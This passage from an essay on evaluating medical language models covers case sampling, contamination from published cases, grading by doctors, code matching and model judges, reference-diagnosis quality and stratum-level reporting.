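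The result also depends heavily on T. If true accuracy varied by 25 points between diseases instead of ten, the pooled estimate for the four tuberculosis cases would be 46%. The researchers may not be able to estimate T well if most diseases have only a few cases.

Pooling is therefore useful for deciding which diseases to study next, but a poor way to show that a model is safe for a particular disease. It pulls unusual results towards the average, so it can overestimate accuracy on a disease that the model nearly always misses. For a disease with no cases, pooling can only predict the group's average, with a wide interval.

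An evaluation needs enough cases of each dangerous disease to measure its miss rate separately. Across the 15 diseases that Newman-Toker and colleagues studied, doctors miss or delay about 11% of diagnoses on average. Measuring a similar miss rate to within five percentage points takes about 150 patients with each disease, or roughly 2,265 in total. Newman-Toker and colleagues note that medical experts generally consider a miss rate below 0.5% to 1% acceptable. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1% for each disease would take about 4,500 patients in total, with no misses. The evaluation would also need patients with similar symptoms but other diseases.

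### Costs and access to hospitals

Doctors' time is likely to be one of the largest costs. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes checking every case and its reference diagnosis, 1,940 cases would take 970 hours, or about 24 weeks of full-time work for one doctor. With 385 cases in each of the 20 groups, the same checks would take 3,850 hours, or nearly two years.

Cases from uncommon disease groups also take longer to find. Only about one emergency visit in 500 has a tumour as its main diagnosis, so a designer would have to search the codes of roughly 49,000 visits to find 97 such cases. Cancer clinics could supply them faster, but patients there usually arrive with cancer already diagnosed or strongly suspected, which would make the cases easier.

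Spreading the cases over several hospitals can matter more than adding cases, because a model's results for patients at the same hospital tend to be similar. Suppose the correlation between results for two patients at the same hospital is only 0.01. The formula for the effective number of cases then implies that 1,940 patients from two hospitals provide as much information about hospitals in general as about 180 independent patients. The same number of patients spread over 20 hospitals provides as much as about 990.

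Privacy rules make using records from several hospitals harder, since each hospital may need its own approval and data agreement. One solution is for each hospital to run the model on its own computers and send back only the number of correct answers in each group. This is simplest for openly available models. For a commercial model, the hospital would need a contract that allows it to send patient data to the company. The hospitals would also have to prepare and grade their cases in the same way, because nobody outside could check the records.

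### Cases the model may have seen

A published case and its diagnosis may have been in a language model's training data. If this is true of 20% of a test set, and the model diagnoses all of those cases correctly and 60% of the new ones, it will score 68% overall.

Prior exposure to test cases can also distort comparisons between diseases. Designers often have to take rare-disease cases from published reports, while common-disease cases can come from unpublished hospital records. A model could then appear better at diagnosing rare diseases only because more of those cases were in its training data.

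The safest cases are unpublished records created after the model's training data ends. Designers can keep the test set private and replace some of it each year. When testing on published cases, they should also turn off web search, or the model may find the article. Changing a patient's age or rewording the text offers weaker protection, because an unusual combination of symptoms may still identify the case.

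When a test has to include older published cases, researchers can compare the model's accuracy on older and newer cases. They would need about 300 cases from each period to measure the difference to within eight percentage points. Lower accuracy on the newer cases would not prove that the model had memorised the older ones, because the newer cases might be harder.

### One large test or many narrow ones

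Researchers could coordinate many narrow tests instead of building one large one. Eighteen teams with 97 cases each would produce the same 1,746 cases as the worked design. Each team could work with its own department's patients and specialists, which would avoid much of the difficulty of recruiting doctors from every field.

Simply combining existing narrow studies would not achieve this, because they differ in their models, prompts, cases and marking rules. The teams would need to agree on a shared protocol before collecting any cases. It should fix:

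- how to select patients, for instance by taking everyone with a given complaint
- how much of the record the model sees, and at what point in the illness
- the exact version of each model, the prompt and the number of diagnoses it may suggest
- how to establish the reference diagnosis and mark the answers

Companies release new models so often that if one team finishes in January and another in September, they may be unable to test the same version. A better plan is for each team to store its cases until every team is ready, then run all the models in the same week. The teams could reuse the cases for later models as long as they kept them private.

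Even with a shared protocol, if each chapter comes from a different hospital, a low score for kidney disease could reflect either the disease or the way that hospital writes its notes. These two explanations would be easier to separate if at least three hospitals contributed to every chapter and each hospital contributed to several chapters.

Specialists also often see patients whom another physician has referred. This was true of 55.6% of visits to medical specialists in CDC's office survey, compared with 3.8% of visits to primary care. Cases from eighteen departments could therefore cover every chapter without testing whether a model can tell a kidney problem from a back problem at the first visit. Patients without a diagnosis may not belong to any department, so evaluators would have to collect their cases separately.

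The most practical design for the family-doctor example combines a general sample with samples of specific diseases. A central team could collect 1,000 consecutive visits for a new problem, 50 from each of 20 clinics. If results within a clinic had a correlation of 0.01, this sample would measure overall accuracy to within about four percentage points. Specialist teams could each collect 150 patients with one dangerous disease, plus patients who had the same complaint for another reason. A team studying spinal infections would include people like the man with back pain and use the notes from their first visits.

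## Grading and reporting results across many diseases

Grading is usually simple in a single-disease study because the answer is yes or no. In an evaluation that covers many diseases, graders have to compare thousands of free-text answers with hundreds of reference diagnoses and decide how close an answer must be to count as correct.

The variety of wording in models' answers is enough to make grading difficult. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 models to suggest five diagnoses for each of 730 invented patients. The patients had 49 diseases between them, but the models' answers included 4,905 different phrases. Some were synonyms for the right disease, some were vaguer or more specific versions of it, and others were wrong.

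Doctors can grade a model's answers, a program can match them to codes in a disease classification, or another language model can judge them. Of the evaluation methods that Zhou and colleagues counted in studies up to July 2024, 66.8% were automated measures such as code matching, 28.1% were human grading, and 5.1% were grading by language models.

### Grading by doctors

Doctors recognise synonyms and can judge whether a difference between two diagnoses matters. Within one field, they often agree closely. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, two raters gave the same mark to 574 of 600 answers (95.7%). Most disagreements were about synonyms or closely related terms.

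Two graders who mark most answers correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two raters' kappa was 0.90.

Agreement is harder to interpret when graders use a scale. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians agreed 92% of the time, with agreement defined as scores within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 5. Identical scores were much less common in the study by Kanjee and colleagues, which supplied some of these scores. Only a 5 means that the model's list contains the exact diagnosis,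 so a 4 and a 5 count as agreement even though the graders disagree about whether the model found it.

The main drawback of grading by doctors is the time it takes. If two doctors each spent two minutes on every answer, grading five models on the 1,940 cases in the earlier worked design would take them about 650 hours in total, and each new model would add about 130. Most studies avoid this by staying small. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies from 2023. Of the studies in which medical professionals did the grading, nearly two thirds had 50 or fewer questions, and nearly half had two graders.

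### Matching answers to disease codes

Lim and colleagues built a program that converts each free-text diagnosis into an ICD-10 code. It finds the 15 ICD-10 entries closest in meaning, and GPT-4o picks the best one. The program's code matched the clinicians' code for 94 of 101 hand-coded diagnoses (93.1%, interval 86% to 97%). Without the GPT-4o step, accuracy was 71.3%.

Ma and colleagues describe how CliBench converts a model's written answer to a diagnosis code using only closeness in meaning. Some of the errors it records at the most detailed level of coding may therefore come from the conversion rather than from a wrong diagnosis.

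Code matching takes few resources and is repeatable. Lim and colleagues converted each phrase once and used the result for every model, so a conversion error affected all models that used the phrase. But the same error can recur for every patient with a particular disease, which could make the models look weak on that disease.

Most of the program's seven errors were small, such as choosing alcoholic hepatitis instead of alcoholic steatohepatitis, a related liver disease. But one error undermines scores even at broader levels of the classification, contrary to Lim and colleagues' conclusion. The program matched "transient fatigue" to a code for fatigue caused by heat, which is in the chapter for injuries.

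Different matching methods can also give different results for the same answers. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 23 models on 625 published cases in two ways. One required the model's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis to have the same code in ICD-11, the newest international classification of diseases. The other required their wording to be sufficiently similar, as measured by a language program. The table shows how often the main diagnosis was among a model's first five answers.

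| Model | Same ICD-11 code | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.6% | 38.1% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini are level by one method and seven points apart by the other.

Some researchers give partial credit for answers in the right part of the classification. Lim and colleagues compare a model's whole list of diagnoses with a reference list of plausible ones, and give credit for shared chapters, blocks and categories. For a patient with bronchiectasis, a lung disease in which the airways are permanently widened, GPT-4o listed the disease but scored only 0.21. MediPhi, a small medical model, left it out but scored 0.57, because more of its list came from the same parts of the classification as the reference list.

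Across all the cases, MediPhi ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy but second with partial credit. Lim and colleagues argue that its lists made more clinical sense. That may be true, but a patient with bronchiectasis still needs that diagnosis to be considered, so partial credit is a useful addition to top-k accuracy but a poor replacement for it.

### Grading by another language model

Language models that grade answers, often called judges, do well on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. Its precision was at least 0.95 and its recall at least 0.96 when checked against one clinician.

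Deciding whether two diagnoses match is harder. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, Med-PaLM 2, an older Google model, agreed with human raters on this decision with a kappa of 0.63. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found agreement from 0.47 to 0.90 in diagnostic reasoning tasks, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for structured medical documents. The studies used different measures of agreement, so these ranges are only a rough guide.

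Buckley and colleagues tested three leading models as judges on five tasks. They counted a model's score as agreeing with the physicians' score if the two differed by at most one point on the two diagnosis tasks, or by at most 10% of the scale on the other three.

| What the judge graded | Agreement between physicians | Best judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of difficult journal cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
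| Diagnoses of emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

No judge was reliable on every task. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%.

A bigger problem for wide evaluations is that the judges disagreed about which set of answers was better. Physicians gave an average of 88% for the journal cases and 78% for the emergency cases, while Claude gave the same answers 71% and 82%. If an evaluation took its rare diseases from journals and its common ones from an emergency department, the choice of judge could determine which group the model seemed to diagnose better.

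Training a judge on a few physician scores can reduce such errors. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on two to 46 cases per task. Training raised its agreement with physicians from 82% to 92% on the journal cases and from 46% to 61% on diagnostic reasoning. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies. A hospital can run it on a single graphics processor, so patient records can stay on site. But it learns to grade like the physicians whose scores it was trained on, so if they graded leniently, its grades will also be lenient.

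A judge may also share blind spots with the model it is grading, especially if both come from the same company. This matters more when the judge has to decide without a reference whether advice is safe than when it only has to compare the name of a diagnosis with a reference.

Only two of the 49 studies in the scoping review checked whether a judge was equally reliable in every specialty, and 13 involved no human experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) argues that researchers should validate a judge against physicians separately for each grading criterion, and the same reasoning applies to disease groups.

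Doctors could grade 50 answers from each of 20 groups, 1,000 in all, in about 67 hours at the pace assumed earlier. If the judge's grades matched theirs on 45 of the 50 answers in a group, the true rate of agreement for that group would probably be between 79% and 96%. Fifty answers per group are therefore enough to find a group in which the judge is badly wrong.

### A near miss in diabetes

Suppose the reference diagnosis is type 2 diabetes with hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar), and the model answers "type 2 diabetes without complications". The table compares the ICD-10-CM codes for the two diagnoses.

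| Level | Reference | Model's answer | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases | Yes |
| Block | Diabetes mellitus | Diabetes mellitus | Yes |
| Category | Type 2 diabetes (E11) | Type 2 diabetes (E11) | Yes |
| Subcategory | With other specified complications (E11.6) | Without complications (E11.9) | No |
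| Full code | With hyperglycaemia (E11.65) | Without complications (E11.9) | No |

How detailed a diagnosis needs to be depends on the patient. If a woman sees a doctor because high blood sugar is making her ill, the doctor needs to treat the hyperglycaemia. If she has come about something else and the doctor can already see her blood sugar readings, leaving hyperglycaemia out of the diagnosis may change nothing.

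Grading at the block level would be too lenient for either patient because it would also accept a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes. Type 1 requires insulin, whereas many people with type 2 can take tablets.

Coders use E11.9, the code for type 2 diabetes without complications, even when a doctor writes only "type 2 diabetes", so the code doesn't show whether the model ruled out complications or didn't mention any. To tell the difference, graders need the model's original words as well as the code. In a similar case, *MTDiag* (2026) treats a heart attack code that doesn't specify the blocked artery as too general rather than wrong.

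Human grading rules also differ on near misses. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* gives full marks for a closely related diagnosis, so the diabetes answer would probably count as correct. *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* gives half a point for a main diagnosis that is correct but imprecise. The clinicians in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* would have to decide whether the diabetes answer was "clinically equivalent", which counts as correct, or only "clinically related", which does not.

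Using the same ICD-10-CM level for every disease favours some specialties, because categories vary in breadth. Pneumonia has separate categories for several causes. If the reference diagnosis is pneumonia caused by pneumococcus bacteria and the model outputs "pneumonia", the answer fails at category level, although the initial treatment may be the same. But glaucoma has one main category for several forms. If a patient has acute angle-closure glaucoma and the model outputs the slow, common form, the answer passes at category level, although the patient could lose their sight without urgent treatment.

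A model graded at category level could therefore score higher on eye disease than on lung disease even if its eye answers were less useful. To avoid this, specialists could decide before the test which answers count as correct for each disease, based on whether a different answer would change the patient's care. Researchers could also publish scores at a fixed ICD-10-CM level so that readers can compare them with other studies.

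### Weak reference diagnoses

Even perfect grading cannot correct a wrong reference diagnosis. Billing codes, such as those in CliBench, can record a suspected disease as if it were confirmed. When only one clinician makes the reference diagnosis, readers can't tell whether another would agree. In the oral radiology study, two specialists independently diagnosed 200 scenarios and disagreed on seven.

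Wei and colleagues had two senior physicians review every case and removed any that either of them found inaccurate or lacking enough information. This makes the reference diagnoses more reliable, but it also removes unclear cases.

In some specialties, no test can settle a disagreement about a diagnosis. Bacteria from a bone sample can confirm tuberculosis of the spine, but no blood test or scan can confirm depression or schizophrenia. Psychiatrists diagnose these conditions from interviews, observation and the patient's history. A diagnosis can also change. A patient treated for depression may have a first episode of mania years later, which would point to bipolar disorder.

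A broad test combines reference diagnoses of very different quality, which can create false differences between specialties. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 90% of patients in both infectious disease and psychiatry, but 2% of the infectious disease references are wrong and 20% of the psychiatric ones are. If reference errors are equally common whether or not the model is right, and its answers never match a wrong reference, it will score 88% in infectious disease and 72% in psychiatry, a 16-point gap caused entirely by reference errors.

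Errors can also raise a score. If a doctor's notes favour a wrong diagnosis and the reference comes from the same doctor, a model that repeats the doctor's mistake will be marked correct.

Researchers can expose these problems by recording how they established each reference diagnosis, for instance by a confirming test, agreement between two clinicians, one clinician's opinion or a billing code. They can then check whether the differences between specialties remain among cases with similar evidence. In psychiatry, they could use two independent interviews and follow patients for a year or more.

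### Choosing doctors for comparison

Buckley and colleagues ask whether a model should be compared with average or expert physicians, and with generalists or specialists. In a broad test, this choice can determine where the model appears strong.

Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of both eye and kidney cases correctly. If eye specialists score 92% on the eye cases and general physicians score 60% on the kidney cases, the model will look worse than doctors at eye disease and much better at kidney disease. That difference could come entirely from which doctors were tested. The 92% is realistic, since cornea specialists scored about that high in the study by Jiao and colleagues.

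Family doctors are the natural comparison for a diagnostic tool they will use. If the tool might replace a referral, researchers also need to compare it with specialists in each field, and they should report the results for the two groups separately. Averaging cardiologists' scores on heart cases with dermatologists' scores on skin cases gives the performance of a team of specialists rather than that of a typical doctor.

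The doctors should receive the same information as the model, and graders should not know who gave each answer. Hiding the source is difficult if the models' answers are much longer than the doctors'. A judge that favours long answers would then favour the models. Only one of the 49 studies in the scoping review tested for this kind of bias.

### What to report

Very different models can look equal on an overall score, because it can hide a group in which a model usually fails. In this invented example, two models diagnose the same 1,000 patients, and the group sizes match the clinic's case mix.

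| Group | Cases | Model A correct (95% interval) | Model B correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory diseases | 900 | 810, or 90% (88–92%) | 756, or 84% (81–86%) |
| Tumours | 100 | 30, or 30% (22–40%) | 84, or 84% (76–90%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 840, or 84% (82–86%) | 840, or 84% (82–86%) |

Model A misses 70 of the 100 tumours and Model B misses 16, but their overall scores are identical. Adding more cases or using correct weights would not reveal this difference in the bottom row, so readers need the results for each stratum.

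They also need enough information to tell which patients those results apply to. The next table shows what researchers could report for the family-doctor evaluation in the previous section, again with invented figures.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Consecutive visits for a new problem at 20 US family practices |
| Cases and distinct diseases in each stratum | Circulatory diseases: 97 cases, 31 diseases |
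| Result in each stratum | 78 of 97 correct, or 80% (71–87%) |
| Strata with no cases | Conditions of newborns |
| Weight of each stratum in the overall score | Circulatory diseases: 6% of visits |
| Source of the reference diagnoses | Confirming test: 61 cases. Agreement between two doctors: 36 cases |
| Physicians for comparison | Six family doctors, who all diagnosed the same 97 cases |

The number of distinct diseases matters because 97 cases could include 31 diseases or only two. Listing the strata with no cases keeps readers from assuming that the overall score covers them.

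The report should also give the grading method, its agreement with doctors in each stratum, and both top-1 and top-k accuracy. A long list of diagnoses can earn credit for good guesses. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most about the first 40 words of each of 50 recent journal cases. The correct diagnosis was among its first ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but its first suggestion in only 12%.

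### What the reporting guidelines require

Three guidelines from 2025 cover parts of this list. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, by Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), is the most general. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every type of study. Its topics include the data, the prompts, and fairness between groups of patients.

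*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out minimum reporting criteria for these studies. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires researchers to state the test's intended use, which helps readers judge whether the cases are suitable. It also requires at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, but a single overall score would satisfy that item.

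STARD-AI builds on STARD 2015, which suits tests for a single condition. In a test of 200 diseases, every patient has one of them and serves as a comparison patient for the other 199. Researchers have to decide for themselves how to group the diseases and which groups to report.

The third guideline, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it describe the model, their prompts and how they evaluated the answers. It is better suited to chatbots that answer patients' questions than to models that diagnose patients from hospital records.

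None of the three requires a table of cases and distinct diseases for each stratum, or a list of strata with no cases, so a study could follow every relevant item and still leave readers unsure which diseases it covered.

Many studies also omit information that the guidelines do require. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most described their background and aims adequately, but they often gave incomplete information about their data and left out details of their prompts. Longer checklists may not help. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's length could discourage researchers from using it. A one-page coverage table would add little work, and journals could ask for it alongside the checklist they already use.
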